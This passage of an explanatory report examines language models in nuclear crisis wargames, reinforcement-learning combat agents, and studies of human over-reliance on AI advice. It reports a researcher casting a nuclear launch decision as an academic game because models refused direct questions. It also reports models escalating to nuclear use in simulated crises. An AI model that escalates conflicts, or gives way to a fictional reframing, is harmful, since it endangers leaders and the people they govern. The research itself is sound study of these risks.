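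In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the training text instead. Books on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons while keeping their doubts private. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models show how models behave, not how people would fight a war. League and Dawson agree but think the behaviour of models is worth studying for its own sake, since leaders will increasingly use AI to help them make decisions. To distinguish between the two explanations, League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, changing only the goals and the menu of actions. Nobody has run this experiment yet.

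Another objection is that the models may treat the exercise as fiction, and there is some evidence for this. Touchent presented the launch decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The same models might refuse, or advise restraint, in a real emergency. But GPT-5.2 kept its strikes to military targets even in a game that did not reward this, which would be odd if it treated the game as fiction. Staff who use models in planning exercises will also be asking hypothetical questions, so the game results apply directly to that use, whether or not they apply to a live crisis.

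### Reinforcement learning in military wargames

Besides language models, the field uses programs trained by reinforcement learning, which do well in narrow combat tasks that a simulator can score. In 2020, one such program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

Larger battles are harder because the number of possible orders grows very quickly. Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, tried dividing the work as an army does, with a learned commander directing managers that direct individual units. First tests of the full hierarchy showed no improvement in performance. A simpler combination, in which a learned policy made the high-level decisions and hand-written scripts carried them out, was more promising. These programs can help planners explore tactics, but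 whoever writes the scoring rule sets the aim of the battle, and choosing that aim is often a president's hardest decision.

### What people do with the advice

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Human control protects against bad AI advice only if the people making the decision can recognise that the advice is bad.

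Leaders often can't rely on AI advice. In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group business problems, some with GPT-4 and some without. One problem was designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, and consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. A current model might solve that problem easily, but consultants would still have trouble spotting plausible errors on harder problems.

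Advice can also raise confidence without improving judgement. José Parra-Moyano and colleagues (2025) had more than 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead, then either talk to colleagues or consult ChatGPT. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of the managers and executives who talked to colleagues. Because the study used only one share, luck may explain part of the difference in accuracy, but it is less likely to explain the extra confidence.

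Some people dismiss useful AI advice, while others rely on it too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with help from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make officials more likely to trust it too much.

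Rivals who consult the same model face a further problem. It might tell each government in the border dispute that the other will back down, and both might then mobilise. In Payne's games between copies of the same model, two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4 and finished by turn 7, while two copies of GPT-5.2 went 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These are single games, but they show that a shared adviser can make a crisis calmer or more dangerous. A shared model may also give rivals different advice, since the benchmark's models made different recommendations to different countries.

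Asking a model the same question repeatedly reveals random variation in its answers but not its biases, which every copy of the model shares. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. A leader who hears the same recommendation from three departments should therefore find out whether all three asked the same model. It would also help if a different model, or a person who knows the rival's politics, argued the other side's case before anyone mobilises.
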